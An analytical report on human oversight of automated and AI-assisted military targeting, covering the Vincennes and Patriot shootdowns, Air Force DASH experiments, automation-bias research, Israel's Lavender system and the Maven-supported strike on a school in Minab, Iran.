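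*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, discusses another possibility, that the crew looked up the wrong aircraft. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number a nearby frigate, the Sides, was using. Soon 4474 belonged to an American naval aircraft more than 100 miles away, so anyone who looked up the old number got the wrong plane. The inquiry ruled out a duplicate of 4131, but that doesn't rule out confusion over 4474. The inquiry's timeline shows an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when the naval aircraft was flying at 448 knots. The Vincennes later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although it was flying at about 380. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it makes a purely psychological explanation less convincing.

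The displays made such mistakes hard to catch. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. Smaller readouts showed altitude as a number but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to remember earlier readings and compare them. According to *Machine Failing*, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer RCA, had pushed unsuccessfully for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s.

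### Who approved the shot

Rogers made the decision after the regional commander had agreed to it. The commander had the authority to refuse, but without a usable live data link he could not check the reports from the Vincennes, so his approval was close to nominal.

Rogers had very little time to use the better information available to him. He had known about the aircraft for roughly three minutes and 40 seconds, most of which he spent on the gunboats. He relied on an adviser for the air picture, and the adviser relied on petty officers. The adviser could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but he testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything" because he reacted to people he considered reliable.

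The software enforced an approval sequence too. One operator pressed a button more than twenty times to request a radar to guide the missiles, but the system rejected the requests because the officer responsible, who repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons, had not completed the authorisation. The sequence established that the right people wanted to fire, but it did not require anyone to confirm the target's altitude or identity.

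About 18 miles away, the captain of the Sides judged the same aircraft to be no threat. Two of his crew took it for a "HAJ" flight, presumably one carrying pilgrims. Their task was easier because the Sides was not in a gun battle and the airliner was not heading towards it. Still, their judgement suggests that a crew could have assessed the aircraft correctly from the data available.

The Department of Defense inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone, but it called his decision prudent given what his crew had told him. The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last of them "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that they settled the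 issue, because an unidentified aircraft was still closing on the ship and ignoring its warnings. Crowe's argument is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the inquiry's view that altitude was one of the most useful signs that an aircraft in the Gulf had no hostile intent.

The crew's errors also passed up the chain of command. Crowe first told the public that the plane was diving, outside its usual corridor and flying faster than 500 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The inquiry contradicted all three claims.

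### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries were meant to stop short-range ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. On 23 March the system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the battery shot it down, killing both crew members. The British inquiry, which *Machine Failing* quotes, found that the Patriot crew had "about one minute to decide whether to engage".

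Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it, but nobody was hurt. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. This time the system had indicated a ballistic missile that did not exist. When several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could interfere and create such "ghost tracks".

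In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, explains how the system shot down the F/A-18 even though commanders had just added a human safeguard. After the loss of the Tornado, he writes, units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before firing.

When the false track appeared, the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode with their launchers on standby, so his order had the effect of approving fire, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. He either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.

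The mode in the Tornado case is less clear. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write that in some of the incidents the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. If Hawley is right about the F/A-18, the Tornado must have been one of these cases. A human would then have been in the loop for the Tornado and on the loop for the F/A-18, and neither arrangement prevented the shootdown.

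### Why the crews trusted the classification

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, blamed the Patriot shootdowns on several failures. The system for identifying friendly aircraft by coded radio reply "performed very poorly", as it already had in many exercises. Batteries received little information from other radars and could be "very much alone". The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

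That trust was poorly suited to the conditions. In 30 days the Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. If the software misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile (an invented figure), it would produce about four false warnings alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. The same software facing 100 missiles and 100 friendly sorties would almost never raise a false alarm. An operator deciding how far to trust a warning therefore needs to know how many friendly aircraft are in the sky as well as the system's error rate.

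Kahn and colleagues note that Army guidance from 2002 had made automatic engagement the default. They also cite criticism that the Army's training emphasised rote drills over high-level judgement.

Hawley had warned against relying on the automatic mode as early as 1992. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are few friendly aircraft. At lower altitudes, the software was "brittle", meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably. Operators, whose job one general described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", had to handle those cases with little practice.

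An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had given the order in the F/A-18 case, because he could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. According to *Machine Failing*, the Army's own follow-up study set out to investigate operators' alertness but ended with a warning against blaming them too much for problems that dated from the system's design.

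### Two services, two kinds of error

Aegis and Patriot can each leave identification to the crew, pick out threats for a person to engage, or fire automatically with a person able to stop them. Kahn and colleagues argue that the services used these options very differently. The Army favoured the machine's decision, while the Navy favoured the human's and assigned several qualified sailors to identify an aircraft even when the system could do so automatically.

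The comparison is useful, but it can't show which approach is safer, because it rests on a few accidents, 15 years apart and in different conditions, and nobody has counted how many correct decisions each service made. Kahn and colleagues also write that Aegis identified the airliner as civilian. The official inquiry contradicts this, because Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that judgement to people. The crew of the Vincennes failed to look at correct measurements, and one of them attached another aircraft's code to the airliner, but they did not overrule a correct warning from Aegis.

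The Patriot crews made the opposite error by accepting a wrong classification, so the two cases call for different remedies. A better altitude display might have saved the airliner, but showing the word "missile" more clearly would not have saved the Tornado. Telling crews to be more sceptical of the machine might have helped the Patriot operators, but on the Vincennes the machine's data were more reliable than the crew's reports. People sometimes reject a false alarm, as a Soviet officer did with a nuclear warning in 1983, but they need some reason to doubt it.

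The Navy disciplined nobody after the Vincennes shootdown. The inquiry recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, a way to make the console's listening range follow the selected aircraft, and crew training with drones that imitated airliners. The defence secretary announced psychological testing for operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

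The Defense Science Board called for more operator control of the Patriot, supported by new software, displays and training. It also called for better identification equipment and safe corridors for returning aircraft. It is less clear how far the Army's habits changed. In 2017 Hawley wrote that the Army still did not fully understand how the Patriot's surroundings differed from Safeguard's.

### The case for automatic fire

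These shootdowns do not show that a person should approve every defensive shot. In an invented example, eight anti-ship missiles appear together 24 kilometres from a ship, each flying at 300 metres a second, and will arrive in 80 seconds. If the ship must launch each interceptor at least 20 seconds before impact, the crew has 60 seconds to decide. At ten seconds per approval, one officer can approve six shots, so two missiles get through even if the officer makes no mistakes. A larger salvo or faster missiles would make the problem worse.

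Human control is harder still against ballistic missiles. Hawley, who criticises the Patriot's automatic mode, accepts that these engagements are too complex and too quick for a person to control each step. In 2003 the Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and a ninth probable one. A failure to fire can kill as many people as a mistaken shot. In 1991 a Patriot failed to intercept a missile that then killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The cause was a software timing error, which an approval step would not have fixed.

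A crew can approve a salvo as a group, or switch on automatic fire for a limited time and sector when an attack begins. A human still decides, but once instead of eight times, and is on the loop from then on. The case for either option is strongest when many missiles are arriving and few friendly aircraft are nearby. It is much weaker for a single unidentified aircraft, like the one the Vincennes tracked for seven minutes, or for nine missiles spread over a month of heavy friendly air traffic.

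Crews can make this distinction only if the system lets them. Hawley's main complaint about the Patriot was that its automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement. A battery commander can change modes in seconds, but adding an intermediate mode means rewriting the software. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a system reaches the field.

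## Experiments on how people use AI advice under time pressure

Experiments can show how often people accept bad advice from a machine or refuse good advice, because the experimenters know which advice was wrong. Accident inquiries can't show this, because they only examine cases that ended in disaster. The US Air Force has tested AI advice in a series of experiments called DASH, but it mostly measured how fast staffs worked and how good their plans were. Academic researchers have looked more directly at whether people notice bad advice.

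### The DASH experiments

DASH stands for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each round, software teams, most of them from private companies, spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets during a fight. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the organisers have divided command and control into 52 choices, and each round in 2025 dealt with one small part of the process.

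In the first round, in April 2025, American and Canadian battle managers had to work out what they could do, and were allowed to do, about things on the battlefield, from attacking an enemy unit to resupplying a friendly one. They first ran through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then through similar but not identical scenarios with the new software, and assessors compared the results (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*).

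The second round, in July, was about choosing a weapon for each target. In the third round, in September, American, Canadian and British staff drew up courses of action, which are plans for who does what and in what order. Their problems included planning an air strike and protecting a disabled ship adrift. In the table below, the first-round figures come from Henley's article. The second-round figures come from The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, except for the error rate, which an officer gave to DefenseScoop. The third-round figures come from Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

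| Round and task | Speed with AI | Quantity with AI | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: possible actions | Decisions seven times faster | Over twice as many problems handled, three times as many valid solutions | Software errors about as common as human errors |
| 2: weapons for targets | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes | 10 options, against 3 | Software errors about as common as human errors |
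| 3: courses of action | Under 1 minute, against about 19 minutes | Several plans at once | 97% workable for the best tool, 48% for people |

The published figures for the second round do not agree. A drop from 16 minutes to 8 seconds is a 120-fold gain in speed, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times faster. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports 30 times as many options, while the table shows roughly three times as many. The officers may have been describing different tools or different measures. The software was clearly much faster, but the exact multiples deserve little weight.

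The 97% figure needs even more care, because it compares the best of several tools with the typical human result. Ohlund gave other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the staff's normal training, and one junior participant had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing, which the software retained but people under stress forgot. The company behind the 97% tool had also reworked the briefing into a form that its software could process. In a war, much of the information would arrive late and incomplete, and nobody might have time to reformat it. Ohlund added that none of the six companies' tools was ready for use, and that drawing up courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can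 carry out.

### The human role in DASH

The organisers concluded that people should keep the final decision. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force in the programme, gave a practical reason when he told The War Zone that the software in the second round produced options faster, but not all of them would have worked. He gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for a cloudy day. One company's tool gave valid recommendations only about 70% of the time, although a single fix to the algorithm would have raised that above 90%.

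In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund uses the loop terms in an unusual way. He says that a human in the loop helps to create the options. With a human on the loop, the computer makes all the recommendations and puts them in order, and the person will "just make some final decisions". By the usual definitions, both arrangements have a human in the loop, because nothing happens until the person approves. Ohlund instead distinguishes them by how much of the thinking the person does before approving, which the usual definitions leave out.

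In the second round, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Nobody can read 300 options during a battle, so the software ranked them, and a battle manager would realistically consider only those near the top. Talbert (2026) warns of this kind of filtering in *The Triage Trap*.

### What DASH cannot show

The biggest gap is the lack of a published Air Force figure for how often battle managers accepted an unworkable plan. The 97% and 48% figures compare the plans themselves, as judged by assessors. The published accounts mention no deliberately planted errors, so DASH doesn't show what effect wrong advice would have in combat, where an enemy may also be feeding the software false data and a mistake may kill people.

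The evidence has smaller problems too. In the first round, the battle managers always worked without AI first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. In the second round, software developers often sat beside the operators and adjusted the tools during the tests. This is a good way to develop software, but it can make the tools look better than they would without that help. The official accounts don't give the number of operators, so readers can't judge how much of a difference might be due to chance.

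The operators' trust in the software also grew during the third round. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen arrived sceptical but left more confident because she found that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" that gave the team a good starting point. That level of trust is sensible for a first draft that someone will revise, but it would be dangerous if the staff had time only to approve the draft.

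### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Psychologists distinguish two ways people misuse a machine's advice. Automation bias is relying on the machine more than its accuracy justifies. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, as the Patriot crews did, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that one would do better to follow it.

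*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn, reports the largest experiment on AI advice and time pressure in a military setting. The participants were about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including Britain, China, Russia and the United States. They had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with partly hidden aircraft and a time limit of ten or seven seconds.

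In most rounds, after the person had answered, they received advice from a supposed teammate. The experimenters randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether the advice was right. After seeing the advice, the person could change their answer or keep it.

Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased, as measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. Those with the least background changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and dropped to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

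This curve is only indirect evidence of automation bias, because it shows how often people switched, not whether they were right to. There are also few people at the top end, since just 25 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly. Armed forces still have reason to be wary of a one-day introductory course, because if the curve holds for soldiers, a little training could make them rely on the software more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

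### Cadets and serving officers

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a follow-up in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task in May 2025. It compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%. These figures are adjusted for differences in age, sex, AI background and skill in the practice rounds. The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians did to whether the adviser had been well tested, and switched nearly twice as often when it had.

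This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training made the difference. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets had volunteered. The experiment also didn't test errors of omission, because nobody could correct an answer in the rounds without advice.

The paper's other main finding is weaker. It reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them any readier to take good advice. But the 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there were about 524 trials with advice. The paper analyses 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to have included trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and changed nothing would then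 count as having rejected good advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin do acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

Better evidence of aversion to AI advice comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in which Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no sign of automation bias.

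The result seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever the screen shows, because the participants were military, the system was realistic and the sample was large. Shereshevsky is right that legal scholars have often asserted without evidence that automation bias affects targeting.

But the experiment compared two sources of advice. A group that approved 70% of the strikes proposed by human analysts and 60% of those proposed by software would be averse to the software, yet might still approve most of its mistakes. The effect of the explanations is also hard to interpret. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), credits them with "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations. If they also made people approve more strikes, that is an improvement only if the additional strikes were mostly good ones. It is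 also hard for any experiment to reproduce the conditions of someone reviewing their hundredth target on a night shift.

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, of the US Army War College, asked more senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges how much they would trust imaginary AI systems used in a large war. Lushenko varied the features of each system at random so that the effect of each feature could be estimated. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports that, on a scale from 0 to 1, full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with control shared between human and machine. The highest level of precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with a moderate level, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with none. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with the highest toll lowering trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest.

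The officers preferred some human control, but they cared much more about what the system did to civilians. However, these are opinions about hypothetical systems. An officer who distrusts full autonomy may still approve a bad recommendation when tired.

### The effect of time pressure

None of these studies isolates the effect of a deadline. The harder rounds in the aircraft experiments gave people less time and also hid more of the aircraft, so either change could have made people rely on the advice. The DASH organisers put everyone under pressure and had no comparison group without it.

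*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathologists with and without AI suggestions, and with and without time pressure. Time pressure reduced their performance markedly when they worked without AI and less when they had it, so the software helped on average. But hurried pathologists also moved their answers further towards the AI's suggestion, and when the suggestion was wrong, they seemed to do worse than time pressure alone would explain. The pathologists were generally reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right.

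If soldiers behave as the pathologists did, an AI tool could improve a headquarters' average performance in a crisis but also make its worst mistakes more serious. The finding still needs to be tested with soldiers.

### The cost of errors in both directions

An example with invented figures shows how the two kinds of error combine. Software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers who catch half of the errors leave 50, and reviewers who catch only a tenth leave 90. Reviewers also add errors by rejecting some of the 900 correct recommendations.

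| Reviewers | Wrong ones approved | Correct ones rejected | Total approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Hurried: catch a tenth of errors, reject 1% of correct ones | 90 | 9 | 981 | 9.2% |
| Careful: catch half of errors, reject 5% of correct ones | 50 | 45 | 905 | 5.5% |
| Distrustful: reject half of everything at random | 50 | 450 | 500 | 10% |

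The careful and the distrustful reviewers let through the same number of errors. But the distrustful reviewers have no skill, and 10% of what they approve is wrong, the same share as with no review. An experiment can distinguish the two groups only if it reports both how many errors people caught and how often they said no.

The kind of reviewer a commander should want depends on how bad each mistake is. Compared with the hurried reviewers, the careful ones prevent 40 wrong approvals but reject 36 more correct recommendations, which is worthwhile if a wrong approval is at least as bad as a wrong rejection. The distrustful reviewers prevent the same 40 but reject 441 more correct recommendations, which is worthwhile only if a wrong approval is more than 11 times as bad. It could well be that bad when the target is a building that may be full of families and will still be there tomorrow. In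 missile defence, rejecting a correct recommendation may let a missile hit a barracks, so refusing advice at random would be disastrous.

More accurate software may not reduce the number of errors that get through, because people may check it less. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of automation bias with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose software makes 100 wrong recommendations and reviewers catch half, so 50 get through. If an update cuts the wrong recommendations to 60 but the reviewers relax and catch only a tenth, 54 get through. If the update cuts them to 30 instead, only 27 get through with the same weaker checking. A large enough improvement in the software can therefore outweigh a serious decline in checking.

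### Where the saved time goes

The people who build and test these tools mostly expect commanders to use the saved time for thinking. Colonel Jonathan Zall, another officer in the DASH programme, said AI frees people for "high-level decisions that require moral judgement", according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. A similar claim came out of the July 2026 round, in which a Space Force officer led a mixed crew. Elizabeth Frost, who leads the Air Force laboratory's part in DASH, said a well-designed team of people and machines can "free up an operator's cognitive resources". Henley gives no figures for that round in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*.

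*Prediction and Judgment*, an article in the journal International Security, makes an economic argument on the same side. It argues that by making prediction easier, AI raises the value of the good data and clear human judgement that prediction needs to be useful. That may be true, but judgement can become more valuable without anyone getting more time for it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes users spending more time on strategic choices and on compliance with the law of war, but only "in a perfect world".

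The Air Force's reports on its own experiments point the other way. In May 2026 it ran a larger version of DASH that chained three tools, which identified things on the battlefield, matched forces to them and drew up plans. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a single tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the software they could finish five or six in the same time. At that rate, each tasking gets about ten minutes and the team is as busy as before. Ohlund welcomed the results of the second round in 2025 because they would let commanders "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously".

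More decisions mean more errors unless the checking also improves. If the reviewers in the example receive 5,000 recommendations with the same error rate, 500 will be wrong, and catching half of them will leave 250. To get back to 50, the reviewers would have to catch 90% of the errors with a fifth of the time for each recommendation.

Shereshevsky has a different worry, that AI could increase destruction even if every recommendation is correct. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armies have always left many lawful targets alone, partly because they could not find or process them all. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human staff that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. With Yuval Shany, Shereshevsky argues that removing this practical limit could produce far more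 destruction without anyone breaking the law. One remedy they discuss is to presume that a strike based on AI advice is unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky concedes that this might encourage the defending side to hide among civilians, and that the argument is theoretical. An army intent on widespread destruction might achieve it without AI.

The DASH results are also inconclusive, because the organisers designed the scenarios to keep the operators saturated with work. Crews with a queue of urgent tasks will use any spare minute to start the next one. A headquarters that sets its own pace could instead take one task an hour, let the software prepare it in ten minutes and spend the other fifty checking the evidence.

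DASH could compare the two uses directly, since it already has the operators, scenarios and software. Two groups of battle managers would use the software, one with the same number of taskings as before and the other with five times as many, with known errors planted in both sets.

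## AI-generated target lists: Lavender in Gaza and Maven in Iran

In two recent wars, armed forces used AI to help process very large numbers of targets and said that people approved the strikes. Israeli intelligence officers told a journalist that they relied on an AI-generated list of people in Gaza, and one officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name. In Iran, American commanders approved a strike on a building that their records listed as part of a naval base, although it had been a primary school for about a decade. Both forces could mostly choose when to attack, unlike a ship's crew facing incoming missiles.

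### Lavender and Gospel

Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist, described the Lavender system in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner site, Local Call. He interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war that began in October 2023. Outsiders have not inspected the software, so the figures in his account come from the officers.

Lavender marks people, while a second system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), marks buildings. Lavender drew on surveillance data about most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It learned the features of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, searched for the same features in everyone else, and gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. People who scored above a cut-off became potential targets. In the first weeks of the war,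 the list included as many as 37,000 people.

The officers said the length of the list depended on where the army set the cut-off. A lower cut-off produces more targets, including more people with little or no connection to an armed group. A commander can therefore get more targets by lowering the cut-off, without any new intelligence.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that it was right about 90% of the time. The army then approved its general use. If the error rate was the same across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were there by mistake. The officers said those wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, whose communications resembled those of militants, as well as militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone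 that had once belonged to a militant.

The officer who spent about 20 seconds on each target handled dozens a day and checked only that each was a man. The armed wings had no women, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. The officer described the human contribution as "a stamp of approval". Even a conscientious reviewer using this check would miss men listed by mistake, such as a police officer or a man with a second-hand phone.

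At 20 seconds each, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, which ten reviewers on duty around the clock would finish in 26 days. The war lasted far longer than that, so the army could have checked every name properly if it had been willing to wait. The officers' account suggests that it wasn't, since one of them recalled superiors shouting for more targets.

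Approval was also only part of the process. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, sent an alert when a marked man entered his family home, where the army often bombed him at night. The officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. A strike could therefore kill a whole family even when the man had been marked correctly. Hours could pass between the alert and the bombing, and officers described strikes that killed a family after the man had left.

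Less is known about Gospel. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that during the 2021 war a new machine produced 100 a day, about half of which the army attacked. Journalists have generally taken that machine to be Gospel. A source in an earlier November 2023 +972 report said that a person looked over each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it. The reports give no figures for Gospel's error rate or for the time spent on each approval.

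### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military rejected the description of Lavender in a statement that the Guardian published, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom the army could attack. Under its directives, analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definition and the army's restrictions, and each strike needs its own assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm. The military has similarly described Gospel as a system that gives a recommendation to an analyst, who then makes a separate identification.

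The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because the military was describing what its directives require and the officers were describing what they did. A database entry can be a lead that an analyst investigates, but it can also become a target if the analyst is told to check only the person's sex. The military's statement doesn't give the average length of a review or the share of entries that analysts rejected, and those figures would do much to settle the dispute.

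The officers' account also calls for caution. The 20-second figure comes from one person, who may have worked faster than others. The 10% error rate comes from a check that nobody outside the army has seen, and it depends on how the checkers decided who counted as a militant. But six people with direct experience described the same procedure in detail, and the military's reply didn't address most of the details.

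Abraham's sources knew that Lavender made errors and did not claim to have trusted it blindly. They said the army had told staff to treat its output much like an order, with no duty to look at the underlying intelligence. If that is right, policy explains more of what happened than automation bias does, and training analysts to be more sceptical would not have helped much. The reports from Gaza therefore need not contradict the earlier experiments, in which Israeli military personnel were warier of software than of human analysts.

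### How the Maven Smart System works

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) says that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

Maven does more than produce a list. Going by the description in Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, its use runs roughly as follows:

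1. The system brings satellite images, radar data, reports from human sources and other feeds together in one program.
2. Image-recognition software helps to identify objects, mainly unknown or moving ones.
3. A language model scans documents and summarises the relevant ones.
4. The system suggests possible targets and helps staff compare ways to hit them, including the fuel and munitions each would need.
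5. Staff assemble the strike by clicking, dragging and dropping, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes.
6. A commander decides whether to strike.

Anthropic's Claude did the third job, and accounts differ on whether it did more. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Albergotti describes it as a tool that scans and summarises documents, and adds that language models are still a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the US government told a court it had also used Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's AI company, to enable strikes on Iran.

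Bloomberg also gives 1,000 as the number of targets hit that day. The reports probably use one number for two different things, since many of the first day's targets were fixed sites that Central Command had listed long before anyone connected a language model to Maven. If both counts were exactly right and covered the same targets, commanders would have approved nearly every suggestion, which would be strong evidence that their approval was nominal.

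### The strike on the Minab school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school was in Minab, a town in southern Iran, less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the Iranian armed forces. The building had once been part of the base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, reports that between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced the building off from the base, took down the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The school also had its own website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times.

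The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to the US armed forces, still listed the building as part of the base in February 2026. Officers at Central Command used that record to create the coordinates for the strike.

On the morning of 28 February, the first day of the war, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school while children were inside. Staff had just announced that it was closing because of the war, and many parents told reporters that they were first told half an hour or less before the strike. Some parents were still on their way when the missiles hit. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, records at least two missiles, while Just Security counts three.

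The time between the missiles matters for judging the people who fired them. Just Security reports that after the first hit the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and called parents, and that the second missile then struck that room. It asks whether anyone reassessed the target before the second strike. But a teacher who survived told Iranian media that the second missile hit less than a minute after the first. If so, it was already in the air when the first one landed, and only a human review before launch could have made a difference.

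Counts of the dead differ, partly because rescuers could identify some victims only by DNA testing. AFP's *What we know about the strike on an Iran school* (2026) adds that the agency could not reach the site to verify the toll because foreign journalists need permission to report outside Tehran.

| Source of the count | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities in March, cited by Amnesty International | 168 | At least 110 |
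| Iranian authorities, speaking to the New York Times | At least 175 | Not given |
| Minab's prosecutor, 9 April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, updated in October | At least 157 | 123 |

The March figure for children does not match the breakdown that Amnesty International (2026) quotes from the Iranian judiciary's news agency, which lists 66 boys and 54 girls, a total of 120. The prosecutor's total includes a six-month-old foetus. Airwars has the firmest figure, 157 deaths, because it matched each one to a name.

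### The checks that missed the error

The false record should have gone through several checks before it led to a strike. The table combines accounts from The Decoder (which relays an investigation by the Los Angeles Times), Just Security and Albergotti.

| Check | What it could have caught | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Routine review of the site | A record that no longer matched the building | Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database |
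| An analyst's note from 2019 | Changes at the site | The analyst entered it in a tool with no link to the target database |
| Target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence | An out-of-date classification | It is unclear whether anyone started it |
| Legal review | An unlawful target | The lawyers would have relied on the same record |
| Human review 24 to 48 hours before a strike | Visible oddities | Usual practice, but it did not stop the strike |
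| Software comparison of old and new images | New walls and entrances | Reviewers had to request it, and it is unclear whether they did |

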